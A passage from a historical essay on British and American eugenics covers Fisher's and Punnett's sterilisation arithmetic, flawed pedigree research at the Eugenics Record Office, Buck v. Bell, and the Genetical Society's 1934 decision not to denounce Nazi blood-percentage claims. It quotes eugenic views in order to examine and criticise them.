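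The reduction in the first generation depends on the starting frequency. Punnett used 1 per cent for his general table, but his estimate for the United States was 3 per 1,000. At that frequency, 30 affected people per 10,000 become 27 after one generation, a reduction of 10 per cent. Bodmer and colleagues quote Fisher as saying "over 11%". Fisher may have divided the drop of 3 by the later figure of 27 instead of by 30, which gives 11.1 per cent. The Eugenics Society's campaign quoted the 17 per cent reduction that comes from starting at 1 per cent.

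Fisher then attacked Punnett's assumptions, including that people choose partners at random. He argued that people mostly married within their social class and that the "feeble-minded" sank to the lowest one, where they often married each other. All the children of two affected parents are affected, so preventing those births would reduce incidence more than Punnett had allowed for. As an extreme example, suppose that all the copies of the variant were in one tenth of the population and that this tenth married only within itself. The incidence there would be 10 per cent, and one generation without affected parents would cut it by 42 per cent instead of 17. Fisher concluded that progress could be as fast as any that medicine could expect against treatable diseases.

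Punnett also assumed that a single gene caused the condition. Fisher wrote that no responsible authority would claim that all cases were genetically alike, and he suggested that there might be several genes, each sufficient to cause it. He was right to doubt a single cause, but this correction lowers the estimated effect of sterilisation. If ten different recessive variants each caused a tenth of the cases, each would be rarer than a single variant causing all the cases, and a larger share of its copies would be in carriers. With random mating, sterilisation would then reduce cases by only 6 per cent in the first generation. Fisher's optimism therefore depended on his claim that the defect was concentrated in a limited number of families, which required evidence from real families.

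### Goddard's pedigrees

Fisher took his evidence from the American psychologist Henry Herbert Goddard, whose book *Feeble-Mindedness* (1914) printed many family trees. Leonard Darwin, then president of the Eugenics Society, supplied the data. Goddard was already famous for *The Kallikak Family* (1912), which traced two lines of descent from one man, one respectable and the other full of "feeble-mindedness" and vice. East had cited Goddard when he declared the condition a Mendelian recessive, and Punnett had started from East. Punnett and Fisher therefore both relied on Goddard for evidence that the condition was inherited, though they disagreed about what sterilisation could do.

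Aylward and colleagues report that later investigators found Goddard's research full of confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication. His method made confirmation bias almost unavoidable. Field workers visited families and decided who was "feeble-minded", including relatives they had never met, some of them long dead. Goddard wrote in *The Kallikak Family* that an experienced worker could infer the condition of these relatives from other people's descriptions. A field worker who expected the children of two "feeble-minded" parents to be "feeble-minded" was likely to record them that way, which would seem to confirm the recessive theory. Poverty and lack of schooling also run in families, and researchers cannot tell their effects from those of a gene by looking at a family tree.

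Critics, including some eugenicists, had questioned the Mendelian account of mental defect before Punnett did his calculation. Pearson's assistant David Heron had accused Davenport and his colleagues of "fallacious methods of reasoning", according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's summary of *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. Pearson and Gustav Jaederhølm used mental tests to argue that there was no sharp line between mental defect and normality, according to the project's summary of *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. If they were right, a rule that assumes people either have a trait or do not could not apply to mental defect.

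In *Feeble-mindedness*, a review of Goddard's book, the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* accepted that visible traits were complex, but called this a "question of secondary importance" beside what he saw as a threat to the intellectual level of the race. He wrote that society had to protect itself because the "feeble-minded" would not take voluntary steps.

### The number in the campaign

By 1930 the Eugenics Society had drafted a bill to legalise voluntary sterilisation. In 1929 a government committee had reported that the number of certified "mental defectives" had almost doubled in two decades. The Society believed it could persuade Parliament if it could get doctors to support the bill. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) uses the Society's correspondence to trace what happened to Fisher's 17 per cent figure over the next few months.

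In June *The Lancet* published a report by Frank Gill, who ran an institution for "mental defectives" in Lancashire. Gill thought the operation safe and sometimes desirable, but he denied that it would reduce the number of defectives, because most of them had ordinary parents to whom no sterilisation law would apply. He wrote that very few of the 2,500 residents of one Lancashire institution had a parent whom a doctor could certify as defective. Other doctors reached the same conclusion from the theory that the defect was recessive. H. H. Carleton, in a medical debate reported as *Sterilization of the Unfit*, thought the original defect lay so far back in the common stock that sterilisation was "merely pruning the periphery".

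Fisher and other senior members of the Society answered Gill in *The Lancet* in July. They wrote that if no defective person had children, incidence would fall by as much as 17 per cent in one generation "even on the most unfavourable genetic and social assumptions". This was wrong because, although random mating was an unfavourable assumption, a single gene and a starting incidence of 1 per cent were not. Fisher's 1924 article had given a lower figure for a starting incidence of 3 per 1,000, and non-hereditary cases would lower it further.

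The Society's president, Sir Bernard Mallet, a retired civil servant, called the estimate "one of the chief weapons at our disposal". He also asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet aimed at doctors. He wanted "something technical and rather difficult to understand", preferably with a mathematical formula or two, to show medical men that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. Clayton complained that the formulas in the study of Jewish children kept critics away from its conclusion, and here the Society's president asked for that effect in writing. Fisher did not write the pamphlet, but the Society made his 17 per cent figure central to one of its own pamphlets and distributed thousands of copies that summer.

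Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who chaired the medical committee of the Central Association for Mental Welfare, called the figure an "absurdity". In his experience only about one certified defective in twenty had a certified parent. Sterilising every certified person could therefore prevent at most 5 per cent of cases, and a voluntary scheme would prevent fewer.

Tredgold's objection amounts to a test of Fisher's model. If 1 per cent of people are affected and mating is random, one in ten copies of the variant is in an affected person and the other nine are in carriers. An affected child receives one copy from each parent, so the chance that neither parent is affected is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The remaining 19 per cent of affected people should have at least one affected parent, nearly four times as many as Tredgold saw, and the expected share would be higher still under Fisher's argument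 about marriage within classes. In Fisher's defence, Tredgold counted only parents with certificates, and the law that set up certification dated from 1913, so many affected parents had probably never been examined for it. But the bill applied only to certified people, so Tredgold's figure was the better one for judging it.

Carlos Paton Blacker, the Society's new general secretary, had to negotiate with the medical bodies, and he asked Fisher what reduction he would defend as achievable in practice, but got no figure. Blacker told the biologist Julian Huxley that Fisher had meant the 17 per cent only as an "academic calculation" to correct the misuse of Punnett's, and urged Huxley to mention it as little as possible. In October Fisher observed that most or all of the committee would now be afraid to mention the result, though they had thought it useful to quote two months earlier. The next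 edition of the pamphlet left it out. Mallet told Fisher that without it the Central Association might endorse the Society's proposals.

The doctors got the Society to drop the 17 per cent figure, but not the policy. People continued to misread the figure. In 1989 the historian John Macnicol wrongly described it as Fisher's estimate of the share of "mental defectives" who owed their condition to heredity. A later study repeated the mistake and credited the figure to Tredgold, its fiercest critic. In 2020 Sir Richard Evans wrote that Fisher had considered 17 per cent of the British population "defective". Bodmer and colleagues, who defend Fisher, and Aylward and McGuire, who do not, both correct Evans.

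### The bill and the Brock Committee

Major Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce the bill on 21 July 1931. The House refused by 167 votes to 89, and 130 of the votes against came from his own party. Some members doubted that people whom the law called mentally deficient could give valid consent. Others saw the bill as legislation against the working class. Medical opinion was also divided. When the British Medical Association's committee on mental deficiency reported in 1932, The Spectator (1932) noted that half its members had already favoured sterilisation and half had always opposed it, and that the report left matters much as they were.

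After the defeat, the Eugenics Society argued instead that rich people could pay a surgeon for a private operation while poor people could not, and that a law would remove this injustice. The legal position was unclear enough to give the argument some force. The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill* stated in July 1931 that sterilisation for non-medical reasons was illegal even at the patient's request, but that a few surgeons would do it privately while most public hospitals would not take the risk.

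Blacker had found a man who could make the case. Mr H, as Aylward and McGuire call him, was a working man with a congenital deformity of the hands and feet. His first five children did not have the condition, but his sixth did, and late in 1930 he wrote to the Society asking for help. Members of its council personally paid for his operation, which he had in February 1931. Blacker then drafted a letter for him to send to the newspapers under a pseudonym. *The Week-End Review* printed it in May 1932, and the Society reprinted it as a leaflet for the rest of the decade.

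Mr H did want the operation, and he supported the Society's aims. Others were interested too. Aylward and McGuire counted 47 enquiries about sterilisation in the Society's files for 1930 to 1936, nine of them from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on their condition. But Mr H was useful to Blacker because nobody could doubt his capacity to consent, whereas the Society had written its bill for people whose capacity was very doubtful. Blacker told him that the bill had always been the "thin end of a wedge".

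In 1932 the government appointed a committee under Laurence Brock to reconsider the question. Fisher represented the Eugenics Society on it and analysed local authorities' returns about the families of "mental defectives". The committee rejected compulsion and unanimously recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation for three groups: people who were mentally defective or had suffered severe mental disorder; people who had, or were believed to carry, a grave physical disability known to be transmissible; and people believed likely to transmit mental disorder or defect. The third group could include people who had no disorder or disability themselves, so the recommendation went some way towards covering the carriers whom Punnett wanted to find. In Parliament, one member thought the unanimity remarkable on so controversial a subject (Hansard, 1934). Parliament never enacted the recommendations.

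By the later 1930s prominent geneticists were publicly criticising sterilisation schemes. In *Heredity and Politics*, Haldane (1938) wrote that applying "our rather scanty knowledge" too early would achieve little and would discredit genetics. Bateson had worried about the same damage in 1921.

### Whose consent

The campaigners always said that the operation would be voluntary. Fisher insisted in a draft letter to the Dean of St Paul's that the Society did not want to legalise it without the patient's consent. Bodmer and colleagues rely on such statements, and on his support for the Brock report, to argue that a reference he wrote in 1948 for a geneticist tied to the Nazi regime does not show that he favoured compulsion.

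The texts of the proposals are less reassuring. According to Hansard, Church's motion would have allowed sterilising operations on "mental defectives" "upon their own application, or that of their spouses or parents or guardians". On its plain meaning, this would have let a guardian apply instead of the patient. Aylward and McGuire describe the bill as stricter, requiring the consent of the patient and the family as well as the approval of the Board of Control, the government body responsible for mental deficiency. A report in New Zealand's Evening Post, *Mental Defective* (1931), mentioned only the relatives and the Board. The Brock Committee said openly that if a doctor was not satisfied that the patient could give a reasonable consent, the doctor should obtain the full consent of the parent or guardian.

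Someone else has to make most medical decisions for an adult with a severe disability, and a guardian's consent is an ordinary safeguard when the treatment is for the patient's benefit. But the Eugenics Society wanted sterilisation for the benefit of the population, and the patient could lose the chance of having children without agreeing to it. Guardians were most likely to decide for the same people whose births the calculation counted as preventable, so the proposal was not voluntary for them, although it was for other people.

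Even a patient's signed consent might have meant little, because the authorities could already hold people indefinitely under the Mental Deficiency Act. In March 1930 a member of Parliament asked whether local authorities had recommended that people leaving institutions should either be advised not to marry or consent to surgery before marrying. Hansard (1930) records that the Minister of Health, Arthur Greenwood, said they had.

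## The Eugenics Record Office and sterilisation law in the United States

Britain never legalised eugenic sterilisation, but 33 American states did, starting with Indiana in 1907, and their laws let doctors sterilise people without their consent. Much of the scientific argument for these laws came from the Eugenics Record Office, which the biologist Charles Davenport opened at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in October 1910. Davenport had learned biometry from Galton and Pearson in London, but according to *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011), he made little use of it in his eugenic work, where he was a firm Mendelian.

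According to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)*, the widow of the railway owner E. H. Harriman gave $10,000 to set up the office. Davenport hired Harry Laughlin, who shared his interest in breeding chickens, to run it. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research foundation that already funded Davenport's genetics station next door, took over the office in 1918.

### How the office found genes in families

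Davenport's staff could not arrange human marriages as a geneticist crosses peas, so they had to infer inheritance from existing families. According to Micklos's *Eugenics Research Methods*, they found a large family in which a trait occurred, recorded which members had it, and looked for one of the patterns that Mendel's theory predicts. Some of the information came from questionnaires that families filled in. The rest came from field workers, whom the office trained each summer to interview relatives and draw pedigrees. It trained 258 students between 1910 and 1924, most of them women.

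The weak point was how people's traits were scored. In *Heredity in Relation to Eugenics* (1911), Davenport included a pedigree of "shiftlessness" in the Jukes, a notorious New York family that the merchant Richard Dugdale had described in 1877. Ceccon (2024), in *At a Glance*, reconstructs how the pedigree was made. Davenport took Dugdale's brief descriptions, some of which rested on the opinions of distant relatives, graded each person as shiftless, somewhat shiftless or not shiftless, and turned the grades into Mendelian symbols. He published the chart without explaining how he had made it. The Jukes were also not one family, since Dugdale had put people with 42 different surnames under a single pseudonym.

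The office's field workers, like Goddard's, scored people they had never met. Allen quotes one of them, Anna Wendt Finlayson, on a Pennsylvania man who had been dead for almost fifty years. Old neighbours remembered him as "a peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep, and he went into the pedigree on that basis.

Researchers could easily read a recessive gene into family records like these. If two apparently normal parents had a "feeble-minded" child, the researchers recorded both parents as carriers and searched the family's past for ancestors they could call "feeble-minded". Few families could contradict the theory outright. The clearest test was a couple who were both affected, because the theory predicted that all their children would be affected too.

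The proportions of affected children could also mislead. Ludmerer notes in *Genetics and American Society* that physicians who collected pedigrees at the time often published the families with many affected members and left out those with only one. Starting from patients in an institution has a similar effect. Suppose that 16 couples, all carriers of a recessive trait, have two children each. On average, 8 of the 32 children will be affected, which is the quarter that Mendel's laws predict. But nine of the couples will have no affected child, so a researcher who starts from patients will miss them. The other seven couples have 14 children, of whom 8, or 57 per cent, are affected. Without a correction for the missing families, a recessive trait looks far more common among the children of carriers than it is, and a trait with some other cause can look hereditary.

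In *The Jukes in 1915*, Arthur Estabrook, one of the office's first trainees, tested whether criminality was a recessive trait. If it were, two criminal parents should have had only criminal children, but some had children who were not criminals. He concluded, reasonably, that criminality was not a single inherited trait. He then proposed that the Jukes inherited "feeble-mindedness" and that this made them criminals, and wrote that he regarded every criminal Juke he had known as mentally defective. Because he made that diagnosis by his own judgement, no criminal in the family could count as evidence against his theory.

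Davenport went on claiming to find single genes in this way for years. In 1916 he published pedigrees meant to show the inheritance of pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin in the diet. In 1919 he attributed the careers of naval families to "thalassophilia", or love of the sea, which he considered a recessive trait carried on the X chromosome. A boy gets his X chromosome from his mother, so on this theory a captain's son could not have inherited the trait from his father.

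### David Heron's critique

David Heron, of Pearson's laboratory, made the most thorough attack on this work in 1913, three years after the office opened. He checked the tables that Davenport and his colleagues had published against one another. The Legacies of Eugenics project lists several of his findings. Field workers had instructions to "make a special search" for the relatives whom Mendel's theory required. Some people listed as having "died early" also appeared as married, with twelve children. Davenport counted alcoholism as normal, as a latent defect or as an open one, whichever fit the theory in a given family.

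Heron also applied the test of two "defective" parents. In one set of data 10 of 112 children were not "defective", and in another 15 of 22. A few wrong diagnoses or wrongly recorded fathers could account for the first figure, but hardly for the second. Davenport explained the exceptions away one by one, with reasons that Heron considered arbitrary.

Heron and Pearson were eugenicists, and they objected to bad method. Heron counted himself among those with "the highest hopes for the new science of Eugenics" and feared that careless work would place it outside true science. He also warned against the eugenic advice that "weakness should marry strength". If mental defect were recessive, the children of such marriages would look normal and pass the variant on unseen. He did not oppose preventing "defective" people from having children if the evidence was good. His laboratory did not always meet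 this standard, as in its later study of Jewish schoolchildren.

Paul calls Heron's critiques very well publicised, and Davenport thought them serious enough to answer twice. He published *A reply to Dr. Heron's strictures* in *Science* in November 1913, and in 1914 the office published a 43-page *Reply to the criticism of recent American work by Dr. Heron*, which he wrote with the psychiatrist Aaron Rosanoff. In London, *A Criticism of the New Nomenclature*, an unsigned 1914 article in *The Hospital*, advised everyone interested in the subject to read Heron and noted that Davenport's claims had already appeared in the daily press.

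The office carried on as before, even though Heron and Pearson had identified most of the errors for which the American eugenicists are now notorious (Spencer and Paul, 1998). *The failure of a scientific critique* argues that a sound criticism also needs the right social conditions to have any effect, and two of those were probably missing here. Heron worked for Pearson, who had led the losing side in the quarrel over Mendel, so American geneticists could treat Heron's pamphlet as a continuation of that quarrel. And the office's money came from Mrs Harriman, whom a London laboratory could not influence. Heron also shared the office's aims, which can't have helped, since a legislator who read his pamphlet would have read that the evidence was poor but the purpose was right.

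### Laughlin's law and Laughlin's figures

Twelve states had sterilisation laws by 1914, but courts struck many of them down and officials found others too confusing to use. Wellerstein explains in *Harry Laughlin's Model Law* that Laughlin drafted a model statute to solve both problems. He published a first version in 1914 and a fuller one in 1922.

The model law covered the "socially inadequate", meaning people in institutions or supported wholly or partly at public expense. Lombardo's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* reports that Laughlin's list included the "feebleminded", the insane and the epileptic, but also the blind, the deaf, orphans, "ne'er-do-wells", tramps, the homeless and paupers. No pedigree could have shown that being an orphan is hereditary. Laughlin had defined his category by who cost the state money, and the office claimed from its research that their condition was hereditary.

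Laughlin made a similar argument to Congress about immigrants. In the early 1920s he served as "expert eugenics agent" to the House committee on immigration, and he compared each nationality's share of prisoners with its share of the population. A ratio of 1 meant that the two shares were equal. The ratios were at or below 1 for northern Europeans and well above 1 for southern and eastern Europeans.

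Joseph Gilman, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, criticised Laughlin's figures in 1924. Laughlin had counted prisoners in 1921 but taken the population from the 1910 census. Suppose a nationality had grown from 1 to 2 per cent of the population in between, and made up 2 per cent of prisoners. The true ratio of its share of prisoners to its share of the population would be 1, but Laughlin's method would give 2. Prisoners and recent immigrants were both mostly young men, and Laughlin had not adjusted for age or sex. Prisons in the north-east, where European immigrants were concentrated, had also returned his questionnaires more often than prisons elsewhere. Laughlin defended using the old census by arguing that immigrants take time to get arrested. Also in 1924, Congress passed the Immigration Restriction Act. The Act had other causes, including existing hostility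 to immigrants, but Laughlin's ratios gave its supporters figures to quote.

### Carrie Buck

In 1924 Virginia passed a sterilisation law based on Laughlin's model. Its sponsors wanted to reduce the cost of the state's crowded institutions and to protect surgeons from malpractice suits. To test whether the law was constitutional, officials chose the case of Carrie Buck, a seventeen-year-old from Charlottesville. She was an unmarried mother, and her own mother, Emma, was already an inmate of the Virginia Colony for the Epileptic and the Feebleminded.

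The state had to show that Carrie Buck was likely to have "socially inadequate offspring". Albert Priddy, the Colony's superintendent, testified that her mother, Emma, had a record of immorality and that the Bucks belonged to a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of Southern whites. Laughlin, who never met Carrie, sent a written statement that largely repeated Priddy's views. According to American Heritage's *race cleansing america*, Laughlin called the possibility that her condition was not hereditary "exceptionally remote". Estabrook, who had studied the Jukes family, travelled to Virginia as an expert witness. He and a Red Cross nurse looked at Carrie's baby, Vivian, and called her "below average" and "not quite normal".

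The judge relied on these remarks to order the operation. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Buck v. Bell*, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

The evidence had the same faults Heron had found in the office's pedigrees. Priddy and Laughlin treated a reputation for immorality as a sign of mental defect, and Estabrook scored an infant by eye. The case was incomplete even under the office's own theory that "feeble-mindedness" was recessive. Vivian could have it only if her father had also passed on the variant, but Holmes based his argument on the grandmother, the mother and the child.

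Historians later established, as Lombardo describes, that Carrie Buck was not "feeble-minded" and that she had a child because a relative of her foster parents had raped her. Her daughter Vivian earned mostly Bs in first grade, got an A for conduct and made the honour roll. They also found that Carrie's own lawyer had conspired with the Colony's lawyer to make sure the law survived. Heron's criticisms had been in print for more than a decade, and a lawyer trying to win could have questioned Estabrook about them.

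Cohen recounts in *Imbeciles* that Laughlin announced that the "experimental period" of eugenic sterilisation was over. By 1931, 30 states had passed a sterilisation law at some time, up from 16 in 1917.

### How many people the states sterilised

By 1924 American doctors had sterilised about 3,000 people without their consent, some 2,500 of them in California. By the time the practice ended in the mid-1970s, the total had passed 60,000, including about 8,300 in Virginia. Lombardo gives no separate count for the years after 1945, but states kept sterilising people in mental institutions for three decades after the war.

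The Nazi government also borrowed from Laughlin's model law for the German sterilisation law of 1933. Doctors sterilised more than 350,000 people under the German law according to Lombardo, or more than 250,000 according to Ludmerer. Laughlin published a translation of the law in the office's newsletter and in 1936 accepted an honorary degree from the University of Heidelberg.

### What American geneticists did

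American geneticists had their own reasons to doubt the office. Between 1910 and 1913, before Fisher worked out the mathematics, Edward East and Rollins Emerson showed in plants that many genes can act together on one trait. This made it very hard to believe that a single gene determined intelligence or temperament. Ludmerer finds that most geneticists lost interest in the eugenics movement over the next few years but expressed their doubts mainly in letters and scientific journals.

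In January 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading fruit fly geneticist, wrote to Davenport to resign from the American Breeders' Association, which published the *Journal of Heredity*. He complained of "reckless statements" in the journal and thought it would be good for some geneticists "to set a better standard". Davenport agreed that the journal represented American biology so poorly "as to make us ashamed at times". The exchange stayed private, and the public went on believing that genetics supported eugenics.

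Late in 1923 several geneticists began writing to one another about the immigration bill, and Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins University published on it. Congress was about to base each country's quota on the 1890 census, which was taken before most southern and eastern European immigrants had arrived. Jennings reworked Laughlin's own data and found that immigrants in the national proportions of 1890 would put practically as many people into institutions as immigrants in the proportions of 1910. Ludmerer judges that the geneticists acted too late to influence the vote.

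In 1925 Morgan wrote that the notorious pedigrees of crime and drink came from families living in "demoralizing social conditions", which could have ruined an average family too. He thought social reform might address part of the problem faster than selection. In 1927 Raymond Pearl, once an enthusiast for eugenics, called its literature "a mingled mess of ill-grounded and uncritical sociology, economics, anthropology, and politics". The psychologist Carl Brigham claimed in 1923 that army intelligence tests showed that northern Europeans were superior, and his study helped to justify the immigration law of 1924. In 1930 he withdrew the claim and wrote that the study "was without foundation".

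All of these people spoke as individuals. The Genetics Society of America debated a statement against eugenics and Nazi race doctrine at its annual meetings in the 1930s but never issued one. L. C. Dunn, its first president, later told Ludmerer that the members could not be persuaded to go on record as a society. By contrast, a committee of the American Neurological Association, led by Abraham Myerson, reviewed sterilisation in 1936, named Davenport and Cold Spring Harbor, and called much of the research on inherited mental disorder "entirely invalid".

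### What closed the office

Only the Carnegie Institution had power over the office, because it provided the funding. In 1923 its president, John Merriam, privately asked Morgan, Pearl and other geneticists what they thought of the work at Cold Spring Harbor. They told him that most of it was second- or third-rate. He sent a committee to inspect the office in 1930 and another in 1935. The second concluded that the staff were spending their effort on "a futile system for indexing" records that almost nobody used. Allen's *Flaws in Eugenics Research* quotes the committee's doubts about traits such as "sense of humor" and "holding a grudge", which only a person's close friends could judge. The committee thought that even records of hair form and eye colour were nearly worthless when an untrained observer had made them.

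Dunn wrote to Merriam in July 1935, shortly after visiting Germany. He said that Germany had based laws on incomplete knowledge and that medical judgement there had become subordinate to politics. He urged Merriam to keep American institutions from committing to any fixed programme.

Davenport had retired in 1934, and Laughlin's health was failing. In 1939 the Carnegie Institution's new president, Vannevar Bush, made Laughlin retire, and the office closed on 31 December. The DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office* records that the office was called the Genetics Record Office for its last six months.

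Historians weigh the causes of the office's closure differently. The Eugenics Archive holds that knowledge of Nazi eugenics ensured it. Allen thinks it is unclear how much the scientific criticism contributed, but finds it hard to believe that it had no effect. Merriam had known since 1923 that geneticists thought little of the office's work, yet the Institution funded it for another 16 years, so the criticism alone cannot explain the timing. It did matter who received the criticism, because the office had answered Heron's published verdict with a pamphlet but had no such answer for its own funder.

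### What ended the laws

Closing the office did not change the sterilisation laws. These were state laws, the Supreme Court had upheld Virginia's, and the institutions that used them did not need new pedigrees. Support for sterilisation had grown during the 1930s, which Paul attributes to the Depression, because institutions could release sterilised inmates and stop paying for their upkeep.

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising repeat offenders. Jack Skinner had stolen chickens and later committed two armed robberies. Justice William O. Douglas observed that the state could sterilise a man for stealing chickens three times but not for embezzling three times, and that nothing suggested a tendency to steal was more heritable than a tendency to embezzle. His opinion protected convicted criminals but left the states free to sterilise people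 in mental institutions, which they did for another thirty years.

Paul attributes the fall of eugenics to the civil rights movement, the campaigns for patients' and women's rights, and scandals over experiments on human subjects, which together made reproduction a private matter in which the state had no business. She does not credit genetics, since eminent scientists were still calling for controls on human breeding in the 1960s. She is explaining the fall of eugenics in general, not the repeal of each state's law, but the dates fit, since the sterilisations stopped in the same decade. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

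## The Genetical Society's vote on Nazi race doctrine

The Genetics Society of America debated a statement against Nazi race doctrine in the 1930s but never issued one. The Genetical Society, its older British counterpart, voted on a similar question on 30 June 1934 at Down House, Charles Darwin's old home in Kent. Members decided by ten votes to five that their committee should not speak for them in the press on questions of heredity.

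The proposal came from E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder. In the autumn of 1933 he had asked the committee to do something about the "grossly unscientific attitude" towards Jews in Germany. As he understood it, the committee preferred to wait until the Nazis had committed themselves more deeply. On 22 May 1934 *The Times* quoted Wilhelm Kube, a Nazi official, who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 per cent Jewish blood. Richardson thought this was specific enough, and the next day he wrote to Haldane, then the Society's president.

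Kube's rule would have covered anyone with a single Jewish great-grandparent, since each of a person's eight great-grandparents counts for 12.5 per cent. But parents pass on their copies of each gene at random, so for any particular gene a person has only a one in four chance of having a copy from a given great-grandparent. The 12.5 per cent is an average over all the genes and doesn't show which traits the person inherited. Most of that ancestor's variants would have been common among other Germans anyway. Belief in blood percentages was older than the Nazis. Galton himself had thought of ancestry as a mixture of this kind, and Richardson wrote that the belief was still widespread.

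### Richardson and Haldane

Haldane (1934), in *Letter from J B S Haldane to E C Richardson*, answered on 24 May that he doubted whether a protest fell within the Society's functions. As president he could protest only if the members asked him to "fairly unanimously", and he did not think they would. He asked whether Richardson would agree that nobody should be discouraged from marrying a European because they had one black great-grandparent. Haldane said he would, but thought many geneticists would not. He feared that "more harm would be done by splitting the society" than good by protesting.

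He was probably right about his colleagues. Provine (1986), a historian of genetics, finds that before 1925 the dominant belief was that races had hereditary differences in important mental traits, and that geneticists' attitudes to race differences did not change between 1925 and 1939.

Haldane opposed the Nazis. In 1933 he had warned students at UCL about Nazi intellectuals who thought it a waste of time to argue with non-Aryans. He told Richardson that he was doing what he could in his private capacity. This had included appearing on a platform with Harry Pollitt, the leader of the British Communist Party, and had, he said, "probably done me no good with the authorities".

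Richardson (1934), in *Letter from E C Richardson to J B S Haldane*, agreed that a split would be very unwise. He admitted that he would find the marriage question difficult himself, especially if it involved his own son or daughter. So he narrowed his request to the science. In his *Draft Letter from E C Richardson to The Editor of The Times*, he placed the social and political side of the Jewish question in Germany outside the Society's province and wrote only that genetics "lends no support whatsoever" to the idea that blood percentages can express what a person inherits. Haldane was willing to sign this for the Society only if the Society asked him to.

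On 15 June Richardson argued that the Society's rules already allowed the committee to act. The Society existed "to promote the advancement of Genetics", and he thought that giving the public proper guidance on genetics did advance it. But he offered to test the members' feeling with a motion. Haldane replied on a postcard, "Let loose your motion." He said he would stay neutral, as he thought a president should, and advised Richardson to find a suitable seconder because there might be opposition.

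### The vote

Redcliffe Salaman, a Jewish potato geneticist, seconded the motion. Four years earlier, when the Eugenics Society was campaigning for its sterilisation bill, he had come to regret the Genetical Society's silence. In a letter to *The Times* in September 1930, he wrote that British geneticists had held themselves "rather sternly aloof" from bodies such as the Eugenics Society, that this had not been wise, and that "retribution has overtaken us". According to Aylward and colleagues, he feared that eugenicists could speak as though the whole profession supported them. Bateson had kept his distance to protect genetics from a political cause, but Salaman saw that the public could mistake this for consent.

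Richardson could also point out that other scientific societies were beginning to speak out. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith had written to *The Times* on behalf of the Royal Anthropological Institute to oppose Nazi claims about race. Bateson's tradition and Haldane's worry about a split weighed against speaking out.

The motion's wording may have lost Richardson votes. He had cut his letter to a single point of genetics, but the motion would have let the committee give the press the Society's views on "any" scientific question about heredity. Sterilisation was one such question, and the Brock Committee had reported on it only months before. A member with no sympathy for Kube could therefore have voted against the motion. Nobody asked the members to vote on the sentence about blood percentages, which few geneticists could have disputed.

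Aylward and colleagues think the Society's authority "might have made a difference for the better". A letter is very unlikely to have changed anything in Germany, but it might have done some good in Britain, where Richardson heard the same nonsense about heredity and readers of *The Times* had no easy way to know whether geneticists agreed with Kube.

### A committee that tried to speak

The Royal Anthropological Institute did try to produce a collective statement, and its experience gives some support to Haldane's fear. In 1934 the anthropologist Charles Seligman set up a Race and Culture Committee, run jointly with the Institute of Sociology, to examine the part race plays in culture. *Science, Politics, and Prejudice* (Hart, 2013) shows from the committee's correspondence that Seligman wanted a united scientific attack on the idea of an Aryan race. Seligman was Jewish, but he kept Jewish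 scholars off the committee so that anti-Semites could not dismiss its report, and the sociologist Morris Ginsberg could only advise it.

Haldane, Elliot Smith and several other opponents of Nazi doctrine joined the committee. Seligman also wanted it to look impartial, and it included two men who sympathised with Nazi racial views, the botanist Reginald Ruggles Gates and the anthropologist George Pitt-Rivers. In April 1935 Pitt-Rivers leaked confidential drafts to Lothar Loeffler, a member of the Nazi Party who ran an institute of racial biology in Königsberg. Loeffler's side admitted in private that the German government's use of "Aryan" was unscientific. But the government could not drop the word without seeming to weaken its laws against Jews, and German anthropologists saw it as their duty to back the government politically. Pitt-Rivers passed this on to the committee as a reason for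 not attacking the term in public.

The committee published a short pamphlet in 1936 with two conflicting definitions of race, followed by members' separate statements for and against them. One defined races as interbreeding groups that were hard to mark off from one another. The other, which Hart attributes to Pitt-Rivers, defined a race as a stock that kept its character as long as it was protected from "internal dilution". A reader would have concluded that scientists were divided, although most of the committee was on one side.

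But Seligman's committee had set itself a much harder task than Richardson's. It tried to define race in words that everyone could sign, which gave two men the power to block it. Haldane's condition that the Genetical Society be almost unanimous would have given a minority there the same power. Richardson asked geneticists only to reject a false account of inheritance, and Loeffler's admission suggests that even some scientists who served the German government would have had trouble defending Kube's arithmetic.

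### What individuals did

While the societies hesitated, their members wrote and lectured under their own names. In 1934 the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered rumours that he was Jewish by telling *The Times* that he was of "Aryan stock". Three days later Haldane, the anthropologist A. C. Haddon and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins objected to "the illegitimate use of the word", because "Aryan" described a family of languages, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report *Savants Take Simon to Task for Aryanism*. JTA's *Nazi Race Theories Unscientific Prof Huxley Tells British Doctors* reports that Julian Huxley told the British Medical Association that sorting people into Jews, half-Jews and quarter-Jews was "entirely unscientific". This was almost exactly what Richardson had wanted the Genetical Society to write. Huxley and Haddon also put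 their names to *We Europeans* (1935), a popular book against the idea of a Jewish or an Aryan race.

Some opponents of Nazi race doctrine still supported eugenic policies. Huxley was an active member of the Eugenics Society. Haldane (1934), in *Human Biology and Politics*, a public lecture he gave five months after the vote, argued against compulsory sterilisation and urged Britain to give citizenship to exiles of proved intellectual ability. But he supported legal sterilisation for people who wanted it and carried a seriously harmful dominant gene, which needs only one copy to show its effect. He also saw a good case for discouraging black immigration into Europe and European settlement in tropical Africa, because he thought the migrants would be ill adapted. He ended by asking that biology not be "harnessed to the car of any political party".

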